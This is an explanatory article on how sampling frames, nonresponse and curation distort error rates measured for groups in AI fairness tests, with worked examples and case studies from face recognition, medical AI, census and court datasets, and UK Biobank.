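# How representative test datasets are when AI fairness is measured across groups

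## What a fairness test measures and what "representative" means

Developers, researchers and regulators usually judge the fairness of an AI system by comparing how well it works for different groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white patients. They run the system on a test dataset, a collection of cases with known correct answers, and count its errors for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines this practice, disaggregated evaluation, as assessing and reporting performance separately for each group. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires clinical trial results broken down by race, gender and age.

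Evaluators report results separately for each group because one overall score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test set with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an overall accuracy of 90%. The best-known real case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women as a whole or on darker-skinned people as a whole. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning a group defined by two or more attributes at once. A test that compared only women with men would have understated how badly the programs performed on them.

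Many of these systems give yes-or-no answers, which can be wrong in two ways. A face-recognition lock on an office door, for example, can keep out an employee or let in an outsider. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the system marks as positive, which here is the share of employees it lets in. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it marks as positive, which here is the share of outsiders it lets in. A low true positive rate hurts employees who are locked out, and a high false positive rate hurts the employer. An evaluator who reports only one of these rates will miss any gap between groups in the other.

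A group's overall error rate also depends on prevalence, the share of the group that has the outcome in question. Suppose a cancer-detection system misses 20% of real tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients in every group. Its overall error rate is 6.5% in a group where 10% of patients have a tumour and 12.5% in a group where half do.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor, tested on data that mirror the population exactly, generally has different true and false positive rates for different groups. The rates differ because the groups differ in prevalence or in their mix of cases, and a group with more borderline cases will see more mistakes. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data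 are representative but reflect real disparities. A gap can thus be real without showing that the developers fitted the model badly, though whether a measured gap is real depends on who was in the test set.

### From the target population to the test set

A fairness claim is about a target population, normally the people or cases the system will be used on. Defining that population includes specifying the conditions of use. For example, a test on well-lit frontal portraits does not measure how well software will count a shop's customers from a wall-mounted camera, which films faces from above in shop lighting.

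Evaluators draw their test cases from a sampling frame, which is the list, place or channel through which a case can reach them. People outside the frame cannot be tested, and the error that results when the frame differs from the target population is called coverage error. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of face images and 4.4% of another. It therefore introduced a new dataset, drawn from the websites of six national parliaments, three in Africa and three in the Nordic countries. The new dataset had a good balance of skin tones and genders, but its frame was limited to politicians in official portraits.

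Nonresponse occurs when people in the frame are missing from the data because they refuse, drop out, leave a question blank, or can't be reached. It can be involuntary. Barocas and colleagues cite work which found that many people with disabilities could not record and upload the video or speech samples that would have improved systems for people like them.

The next step after collection is curation, in which evaluators decide which records to remove, merge, relabel or keep. A common mistake occurs in testing face-identification software, which can name a face only after a separate program has detected it. If the evaluators keep only the images in which detection succeeded, they exclude everyone whose face the detector missed, and the full system looks better than it is.

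To count in a fairness test, a case also needs a group label and a recorded outcome. The group label records which group a person belongs to, and it may be self-reported, assigned by an observer or inferred. Some outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision approved, released or tested, which statisticians call selective labels. Lenders, for example, learn who repays only among the applicants they approved.

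Selection is any process that determines which members of the target population end up in the test set. Everything described above is a form of selection, and a simple formula gives its effect on a measured error rate.

### How selection changes a measured error rate

Consider one group only. Give every member two numbers. S is 1 if the person is in the test set and 0 otherwise; E is 1 if the system errs on that person and 0 otherwise. The true error rate is the average of E over the whole group. The measured error rate is the average of E over the people with S = 1, which equals the group average of S × E divided by the group average of S. Subtract the true rate, put everything over the same denominator, and the numerator becomes the average of S × E minus the product of the two averages. That is the definition of a covariance, so:

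$$\text{measured error rate} - \text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{Cov}(S, E)}{\text{selection rate}}$$

The selection rate is the share of the group that is in the test set. The covariance is positive when the people on whom the system errs are more likely than others to be in the test set, negative when they are less likely, and zero when selection is unrelated to error. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out this identity for averages of any kind in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). He stresses that it is plain algebra and holds for any dataset, random sample or not, provided the recorded values are correct. For the true positive rate, the identity applies to the group's actual positives, and for the false positive rate, to its actual negatives.

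In a worked example, Group B has 1,000 members, of whom 800 are easy for the system and 200 are hard. The evaluators manage to include half of the easy cases and a tenth of the hard ones.

| Group B | People | Errors | Error rate | In the test set | Errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 800 | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Hard cases | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 420 | 24 |

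The measured rate is 24 out of 420, or 5.7%, which is 2.3 percentage points below the true rate of 8%. The formula gives the same shortfall. The average of S × E is 0.024 and the selection rate is 0.42, so the covariance is 0.024 − 0.42 × 0.08 = −0.0096. Dividing by 0.42 gives −0.023.

If group A has an error rate of 5% and the evaluators measured it correctly, the true gap between the groups is 3 points, but the published gap is 0.7. Most readers would take 0.7 for noise. The same mechanism can also produce a gap where none exists. If A's true rate were also 8%, the same as group B's, the test would show the system doing 2.3 points worse on A. Distortions in the two groups' rates cancel only if they are the same size.

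A test set can have the wrong share of each group or the wrong mix of cases within a group. Suppose the true error rate is 5% for group A and 8% for group B, and each group makes up half of the target population, so the overall rate is 6.5%. A test set that is 90% A will put the overall rate at 5.3%, but if the evaluators picked the members of each group at random, they will still find about 5% for A and 8% for B. The wrong mix of cases within B, however, distorts B's error rate and therefore the comparison between the groups, which is the purpose of the fairness test. The headcount by group that dataset documentation often provides can reveal wrong shares but not a wrong mix.

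### More data of the same kind

Recruiting twice as many people in the same way does not change the error in the estimate. In the example, the evaluators would end up with all 800 easy cases and 40 of the hard ones, and would find 48 errors among 840 people, which is again 5.7%. The covariance and the selection rate it is divided by both double, so their ratio stays the same. But the estimate looks more certain, because the usual 95% confidence interval narrows from 3.5% to 7.9% with 420 people to 4.1% to 7.3% with 840. The larger test therefore excludes the true value of 8% by a wider margin.

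Meng rewrote the identity to express the error as the product of three factors: the correlation between being recorded and the quantity of interest, a term that depends only on the fraction of the population recorded, and the spread of the quantity. With random sampling, the correlation is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows. Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation greatly increases the error. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has the same average squared error as one based on a simple random sample of about 400.

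A government portal recorded the doses given in India's 2021 vaccination campaign, so the right answer was known. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with that record between May and September. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 37% on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14%. Neither survey is a fairness test, and vaccine uptake is easier to count than a classifier's mistakes, but the algebra is the same. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) makes Meng's argument for machine learning, that extra data cannot make up for biased sampling.

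### Three ways for cases to be missing

Whether evaluators can correct for missing cases depends on why those cases are missing. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three classes and gave them names that have confused people ever since. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them as follows.

Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same probability of being missing. Examples include readings lost because a scale's batteries ran out, and a simple random sample, which leaves out most of the population by chance. If a disk failure destroyed a random third of the records for group B, the measured rate would stay near 8% but become less precise. The simplest remedy for missing data is complete-case analysis, which drops every record that has a missing value. It is generally safe only when data are missing completely at random.

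Data are missing at random, rather than missing completely at random, when the probability of being missing is the same only within categories that the evaluators can observe. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with blood-pressure readings in health records, where doctors measure older and sicker patients more often. In a simulation of 100,000 patients, the reading was missing for 80% of young people without heart disease but only 10% of elderly people with it, so the recorded pressures were too high overall. Among patients with the same age group and heart status, recorded and missing pressures were similar. The same reasoning applies to Group B if the evaluators know which cases are easy and which are hard. They can measure the rates of 5% for easy cases and 20% for hard ones correctly, weight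 them by the true proportions of 80% and 20%, and recover the overall rate of 8%.

The most difficult kind of missing data is missing not at random, where cases go missing for reasons that the recorded variables do not capture, often because of the missing value itself. Doctors are more likely to record the weight of a patient who is visibly overweight, and sorting patients by age and illness does not remove that bias. This kind of missing data damages a fairness test when a system's failures drive people out of the data. Suppose a voice assistant fails on 40 hard cases, and half of them give up before it saves a recording. The remaining hard cases are 160 successes and 20 failures, so the measured error rate is 11% when the true rate is 20%. Restoring the hard cases to their proper share of the data would still leave group B's measured error rate at 6.2%.

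Bhaskaran and Smeeth say evaluators cannot find out from the data alone which class they are in. The assumption that data are missing at random concerns values nobody has seen, so evaluators have to defend it with background knowledge. Pfohl and colleagues conclude something similar about fairness tests. When selection depends on the outcome together with a person's characteristics or group, a model can look well calibrated in the collected data but be wrong for the target population, and evaluators cannot detect this without knowing how the selection worked.

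### A miniature, or coverage of every kind

People usually want a test set to be "representative", but the word has at least two conflicting meanings. It entered statistics in 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed that a partial survey could give an "approximate miniature" of a country. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how it has since gained other senses, including typicality, inclusiveness and general soundness. Some researchers use the related phrase "representation bias" for a sample whose proportions differ from the population's, while others use it for a sample whose proportions are right but in which a small group does badly because its proportion is small.

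*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes the senses of "representative" that matter for AI. A miniature contains every kind of case in the same proportions as the target population. A sample with coverage also contains every kind of case, but in any proportions. The study reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found some appeal to coverage in 61% of them and to the miniature in 14%. About 9% simply asserted that their data were representative.

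They then compared the two ideas by predicting income from US census data. They held back a fifth of the records of 195,665 working Californians for testing and drew samples of about 31,000 from the rest. For the miniature, they divided people into 54 cells by age, sex and race and sampled each cell in proportion to its size. For one of the coverage samples, they gave people with unusual records a higher chance of selection. The miniature matched the population's racial make-up almost perfectly and was the least racially diverse sample.

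A model trained on the miniature predicted Californian incomes more accurately, with a squared error of 0.792 against 0.832 for a model trained on the coverage sample. But the coverage model was fairer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the disparity between its predictions for White people (62% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%) was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the miniature model. The coverage model was also more accurate in 41 of the 50 places tested outside California (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico).

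Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard varied the training data and tested every model on the same held-out Californians. Their results therefore reflect what a model learns from each kind of sample, and don't directly show what an evaluator would see with a different test set. The disparity of 0.24 or 0.16 is a distance between distributions of predictions, so it can shrink without the model getting better at predicting Native American incomes. The trade-off still applies to testing, though, as group B shows.

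To estimate how much more often the system will fail members of B than members of A once it is in use, evaluators need a test set that is a miniature of the target population, at least within each group. How many people to take from each group is a separate decision. A test set of 500 easy and 500 hard cases from B has excellent coverage, but it puts the error rate at 12.5%. Like the earlier figure of 5.7%, this differs from B's true rate of 8%. If the evaluators know the true proportions of easy and hard cases, they can recover the 8% by weighting, which means counting some cases more than others. Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population must have had some chance of being in the test set.

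Now suppose they want to know whether the system fails badly on any kind of person. A miniature of 100 people from B contains 20 hard cases and perhaps four errors among them, so the true error rate on hard cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Testing 500 hard cases would narrow that range considerably. Coverage is also the better choice if they may later use the system in places with a different mix of people.

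A test set that mirrors the population has another weakness when the aim is to explain a gap between groups, because it copies the population's accidental correlations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that face-recognition systems missed more true matches for images of Asian people than for images of Black or white people. It added that the reason might be differences in the time between the two photographs in each pair. Barocas and colleagues therefore consider a test set that mirrors the population good enough for exploring, but want one that covers the relevant conditions for every group before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

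Neither meaning defines what counts as a "kind" of case. Chasalow and Levy point out that a test set can't be a miniature of the population on every variable at once, so somebody has to choose the variables, and coverage depends on the same choice. In the example, the evaluators knew which members of group B were hard cases. In practice, they are more likely to know age, sex and race. A test set can match the population on all three and still lack the hard cases if the difficulty comes from something that nobody recorded, such as an accent, a cheap camera or an illness.

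## Sampling frames: which people and places can enter a test set

Evaluators rarely have a list of everyone a system will be used on. They usually start from a collection that somebody assembled for another purpose, such as news photographs, visa applications, patients' scans or court files. How far such a frame distorts a group's error rate depends on how many of the group's members are outside it and on how differently the system performs on them:

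$$\text{error rate in the frame} - \text{true error rate} = \text{share outside} \times (\text{error rate inside} - \text{error rate outside})$$

The covariance formula also applies here, with a test set that contains everyone in the frame. Suppose that in both groups the system errs on 5% of the people inside the frame and 15% of those outside it, and that the frame misses 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The true error rates are then 6% for A and 9% for B, but the measured rate is 5% for both, so the 3-point gap does not show up. Without overlap, weighting cannot recover the gap, because the test set has no people from outside the frame to weight more heavily.

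A sampling frame can also exaggerate a gap between groups if it misses people in one group whose cases are easy for the system. But the things that keep people out of a dataset, such as a cheap phone or a long drive to the nearest hospital, often make their cases harder for the system too. Sampling frames therefore probably hide gaps more often than they exaggerate them.

### Web photographs of public figures

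For years, researchers who tested face software took their pictures from the web, where news captions identified the people shown. One influential collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, came from Yahoo news stories, so it excluded anyone who was never in the news. It also excluded any face that its compilers' detection program missed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the collection was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. It also cites a face-recognition system that scored 97.35% on the collection, a result that the system's developers did not break down by race or gender.

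In 2015 the US government released IJB-A, a set of images of 500 public figures. Its makers avoided using face detectors because they wanted the set to be more geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru audited it together with Adience, a 2014 benchmark for software that guesses age and gender. They classified one photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose photographs were clear enough to label. IJB-A contained about 22 darker-skinned women.

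The replacement test set in "Gender Shades", the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. To get enough women, the researchers chose countries from a ranking of parliaments by gender balance. They took Rwanda, which had the highest share of women in the world, the next two African countries on the list, Senegal and South Africa, and three European countries, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In April and May 2017 they ran three commercial gender classifiers on the portraits.

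| Group | Share of the benchmark | Microsoft error rate | Face++ error rate | IBM error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A skewed mix of skin types in a test set can take more than a third off the measured gap in error rates between women and men. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of the women in the parliaments and 5.6% of the men, a gap of 14.7 points. With the older IJB-A's mix of skin types and the same error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men, it would have misclassified 12.0% of women and 2.8% of men, a gap of 9.3 points. In practice the error rates would have changed too, because the photographs in IJB-A vary much more in pose and lighting.

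In the new frame, most of the African members had darker skin and 97% of the Nordic members had lighter skin, so differences in how the parliaments photographed their members could have been mistaken for differences between skin types. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal did vary more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The three programs still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men. Photography alone cannot explain a difference that large, though this check included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

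The frame of parliamentarians includes no children and no parliament from Asia or the Americas. Its portraits were posed in steady light, so Buolamwini and Gebru called the sample optimistic and expected more errors on everyday pictures. The portraits cannot be used to determine whether those extra errors would fall equally on all four groups, or why the programs failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but politicians in office dress are a narrow sample of how women and men present themselves. The labellers recorded everyone as male or female from names, titles and appearance, so the results do not measure how the programs perform on transgender people.

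Those error rates are out of date. Microsoft quickly improved its program for Black women by balancing its data, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists. The same report cautions that equal numbers of faces from each group do not fix a sampling frame drawn from the web. The dataset BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysts found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture. If photographs of different groups come from different kinds of website, the measured gap in error rates can be too large as easily as too small.

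### Visa, border and police photographs

Governments have far larger photo collections than any researcher could assemble with permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses some of them to test face-recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. It keeps the photographs private, which makes it hard for developers to tune their algorithms to them. NIST uses more than a million pairs of photographs of the same person to estimate how often an algorithm misses a true match, and more than a billion pairs showing different people to estimate how often it makes a false match.

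The photographs come from three main sources. Visa-style application photographs are the best quality, because staff take them with a dedicated camera, in good light and with the person facing forward. Border-crossing photographs are of medium quality, with more tilted heads, bad cropping and poor exposure. Only the mugshots come with a record of race. The set that NIST (2019) introduced covers 17 years, and the agency reported results on it for Black and white women and men.

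For the visa and border files, NIST knows only where people were born, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the agency therefore leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. This frame excludes a Black woman born in London or an Asian American born in Chicago. It also excludes anyone who has never applied for a visa or been photographed by an officer at a border crossing.

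Photograph quality affects missed matches more than false matches. NIST's public results page, *FRTE Demographics*, explains that missed matches depend heavily on bad photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very short person. False matches happen even with perfect photographs, because the algorithm rates two different people as similar, and they may be more common in groups that were scarce in its training data. A sampling frame of good photographs will therefore tend to hide group differences in missed matches but not in false matches. NIST's results fit this pattern, with fairly small differences between groups in missed matches and very large ones in false matches.

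The Federation of American Scientists' summary of NIST's March 2025 table found that, among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. With the top algorithm, West African women over 65 had 358 times as many false matches as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such extreme ratios are unreliable because they divide one noisy estimate from a small group by another. Clerical mistakes can also inflate them. If an office files someone's photograph under the wrong name, a correct match will look like a false one, and some countries may have more of these mistakes than others. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face-recognition company, told the Federation that racial differences in practice are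 closer to a factor of 1.5. No published data supports his figure, but vendors do see photographs that NIST's frame lacks.

The measured rate of false matches also depends on which pairs of people the evaluators compare. NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In his talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) gave results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. It falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was at most 1 in a million. A test that paired people at random from all over the world would consist mostly of pairs like these, which are easy to tell apart, so it would greatly understate the risk that the algorithm accepts someone using a lookalike's passport.

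Searches add a complication because the system compares each new photograph with a whole gallery of enrolled people. In one of NIST's examples, women born in East Asia set off about 200 times as many false alarms as women born in Eastern Europe, and women born in West Africa about 19 times as many. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false alarms match a woman to another from the same region, and each enrolled woman adds the same small chance of one, adjusting for group size changes the ratios from 200 and 19 to roughly 60 and 50. This estimate is rough because some algorithms do not search by simple one-to-one comparisons, but it suggests that the apparent tenfold difference between East Asian and West African women came mostly from who was in the gallery. NIST cautions that these search figures do not carry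 over to other galleries. A police force whose gallery contains a disproportionate number of Black people should expect more false alarms for Black people than NIST's figures would suggest.

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the ranking of the best algorithms had changed but the demographic differences remained. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of the same companies' algorithms and found that some companies had reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years, while at others the ratio had grown even as errors became rarer for everyone. For NIST's separate test of software that estimates age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May that differences between groups were shrinking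 among the newest entries.

All of these figures describe people photographed by an official camera. An algorithm that misses about 1 in 500 matches between mugshots misses about 1 in 30 when it compares kiosk photographs with visa photographs, and surveillance footage is even harder to match. No large collection of surveillance images identifies the people in them and records their groups, so nobody has properly measured the gap between groups on the images that lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that differences between groups grow as the task gets harder.

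### Hospital archives

Medical AI researchers mostly use the records of the hospital they work in. Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz of Stanford University reviewed five years of papers, up to 2020, that had trained a deep-learning system to make diagnoses. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that of the US studies whose patients the three could locate, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Thirty-four states did not appear. *Bulk of clinical AI systems’ data comes from just 3 states*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted Kaushal as saying that the datasets kept coming from "the Stanfords and UCSFs and Mass Generals".

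The Stanford review counted training data, but developers commonly hold back part of the same archive for testing, which gives the test set the same frame. That frame leaves out people who go to rural clinics, who rarely see a doctor, or whose local hospital has an older scanner. If one group relies on such places more than another, and the system does worse on scans from them, the test will understate the gap between the groups.

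A hospital's archive can also lack the difficult cases from a group that the hospital treats. Suppose members of group B reach a teaching hospital only when their tumours are advanced. Large tumours are easier to see, so the system will have a high true positive rate for B in the archive, even if it would miss many of B's early tumours elsewhere. If local doctors instead refer only their most puzzling patients from group B, the system will look worse on B than it would in ordinary use.

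Some sampling frames are wider. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested software that looks for bleeding and blocked arteries in the brain, using an archive with scans for bleeding from 204 cities in 44 states. The paper contrasts this with the Stanford review, in which 56 studies together included no data from 34 states.

Coverage is even more uneven between countries. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 7,314 medical AI studies. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* reports that 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. More recent counts differ in detail, partly because they cover different kinds of data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed about 390 clinical models,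 of which 126 came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong combined, 86 from the European Union and 70 from the United States. For public collections of abdominal CT scans, *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) found that about 75% came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers only systems that regulators had approved or that hospitals were already using. Chen, Li and Lin found 510 studies up to January 2024 but excluded 339 because the papers lacked details about patients or performance. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 were from China, 31 from the United States, 11 from the United Kingdom and 10 from South Korea. Only about eight were from lower-middle-income countries, and none were from low-income ones. Even within China and the United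 States, the patients came mainly from richer regions and cities.

Chen and colleagues also compared tests done where developers had built a system with tests done elsewhere. In the place of development, the systems were right 82.9% of the time and human practitioners 77.3%. In another city or country, the systems were right 74.1% of the time and the practitioners 76.3%. Different studies tested different systems, so the drop of almost 9 points does not measure how much accuracy any one system would lose in a new place. However, the practitioners judged the same cases as the systems and lost only one point, so it is unlikely that harder cases explain the drop. A hospital in a country without test data should expect less than the published accuracy. There are too few studies from such places to tell whether it should also expect a wider gap between its own groups of patients.

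### Court and census records

To test systems that score loan applicants, job seekers or defendants, researchers have relied on very few tables of data about people. The most popular, Adult, contains 48,842 records from 1994 and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used it.

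Adult's documentation gives its source as the "1994 Census database", which is misleading, since a census tries to count everyone. Ding and colleagues traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households that asks additional questions about income once a year. They compared Adult's columns with more than 400 survey variables, matched almost every column exactly, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 records. One column turned out to be a weight for how much each record should count, which the Census Bureau had calculated to make the sample representative of the US population. An evaluator who ignores these weights may get results that don't describe American workers in 1994.

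The Adult dataset includes only people over 16 with some income and some paid working hours. This excludes the unemployed, most pensioners and anyone who cares for a family full-time. Because the data come from a household survey, they also exclude people in prison and people without a home.

The choice of a $50,000 threshold, almost twice the median income of $26,000, affected fairness researchers' results more than any of this. About 24% of Americans with an income earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A program that predicted that nobody earned that much would therefore have been correct for 88% of Black people and 89% of women. An ordinary statistical model trained on Adult was correct for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. The higher accuracy for these two groups mostly reflects how few of their members earned more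 than $50,000, although judged by accuracy alone, the model seems to favour the groups that usually do worse.

Because their rebuilt version contained actual incomes, Ding and colleagues could move the threshold anywhere between $6,000 and about $70,000. They tracked demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model marks as positive, and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. The gaps between groups on both measures changed considerably with the threshold. Methods that equalise the groups reduced accuracy much more at a threshold of around $25,000 than at around $50,000. At high thresholds, so few people were actual positives that the estimates were too imprecise to compare the methods.

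"Retiring Adult" introduced Folktables to replace the Adult dataset. Folktables is a set of prediction tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. Its records come from the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million households a year and is mandatory by law. Researchers can pick any state or Puerto Rico and any year from 2014 to 2018, so they can change the sampling frame and see how the results change.

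When Ding and colleagues trained an income model in one state and tested it in the others, both its accuracy and the gap between racial groups could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its home state often failed to do so elsewhere. Changing the year instead of the state mattered much less. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap in demographic parity hardly changed. An old national sample may therefore be a better test set than a recent sample from a different state, at least for income over a few stable years.

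The gap was wider in the larger survey. In the 1994 data, a model's true positive rate was 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. In the 2018 data, which had 32 times as many records, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues attribute the increase to persistent inequality. But part of it may come from the $50,000 income threshold, which stayed the same while wages rose. By 2018, about 37% of the people in the data earned more than that.

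COMPAS, another standard dataset, has a much narrower frame. It is named after a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's chance of committing another crime. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) lists 7,215 records in the dataset, with sex and race as the sensitive attributes. All the records come from Broward County, Florida, so the frame is narrow even before researchers drop any of the smaller racial groups. A false positive rate for Black defendants in COMPAS describes only that county, which has its own police, prosecutors and judges. Given how much the income results varied between states, there is little reason to expect a gap between groups in one county to hold for the country.

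Court records also include only people the police arrested, which can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose 100 defendants from group B will not reoffend, and the tool marks 40 of them as high risk, a false positive rate of 40%. Now suppose the police begin to arrest members of B for trivial offences and bring in another 100 people who will not reoffend. The tool marks only 10 of them as high risk, so the rate falls to 50 out of 200, or 25%. The tool has not changed, and it still marks the original 40 people as high risk. If policing of group A stays the same, heavier policing of B will make the tool look fairer to B.

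### Paid crowds

Evaluators who cannot find a suitable dataset can pay people to create one. They recruit participants through online platforms and ask them to read sentences aloud, upload pictures of themselves or answer questions. Unlike scraping the web, this lets participants give consent and state their own race, gender and age, and it lets evaluators keep recruiting until they have enough people from each group.

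When a test set is collected through a crowdwork platform, the sampling frame is the people who have joined the platform. They need a working device, a decent internet connection, spare time, a language the platform supports and a way to receive small payments. People who struggle with technology are unlikely to join, and they may also be the people a voice assistant understands worst. If they are more common in one group, such as older people, the test will make the gap in performance between groups look smaller than it is. A recruitment quota for people over 70 does not fix this, because it will be filled by those who are comfortable doing paid work online.

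The measured gap between groups can be too large if the evaluators recruit and record groups in different ways. A company might record its American speakers in a quiet office and pay crowdworkers in Nigeria to record themselves on their own phones. The system will then make more errors on the Nigerian recordings, and the evaluators won't be able to tell how many are due to accents and how many to microphones.

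## Nonresponse: who agrees to be in the data

People in the sampling frame still have to agree to take part. Some refuse, some never answer, and evaluators turn others away because of their age, language or address. A few join and later withdraw consent. Any of these can change the mix of cases within a group, and more in one group than in another.

The formula for people outside the frame also applies to people in the frame who do not take part. The response rate gives the share who are missing but not how differently the system performs on them, so a group with a higher response rate can still be measured less accurately. Suppose 10% of group A take part, for reasons unrelated to how well the system works on them. The system errs on 5% of both participants and nonparticipants, so the test measures A's error rate correctly. In group B, 80% take part, but the system errs on 5% of participants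 and 20% of nonparticipants. B's true error rate is 8%, but the test finds 5%, the same as for A.

A high response rate does limit how far off the measured error rate can be. If 95% of group B had taken part, and the error rates among participants and among refusers had each stayed the same, the measured rate would have been only 0.75 points too low. With a response rate of 5%, it would have been more than 14 points too low. When the response rate is low, the measured rate can therefore be far off, but it is not necessarily so.

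### Volunteers in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research database of health, lifestyle and genetic information on about half a million people. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. To find out how participants differed from everyone invited, *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared them with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate.

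| | Census, same ages and areas | UK Biobank participants |
|---|---|---|
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Too ill or disabled to work | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% |
| Have a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% |

These figures imply that about 5.9% of the white people invited took part, but only 2.7% of everyone else.

Volunteering also distorted comparisons between groups. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were slightly less likely to do so, probably because older people in poor health tended not to volunteer. If a diagnostic system made more mistakes on sick people, a test on these volunteers could miss its higher error rate for older people or even show a lower one.

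Van Alten and colleagues checked 21 such associations and found that volunteering had biased all of them. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but among the volunteers the difference was only 30 points. Some earlier researchers who studied which habits and conditions predict death had concluded that volunteer bias hardly mattered. When van Alten and colleagues repeated that kind of analysis with weights, most results changed little, but the estimated death rate of people who did no exercise rose from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of very active people. All of these results came from volunteers recruited at the same 5.5% response rate, so no one could have used that rate to work out which results to trust.

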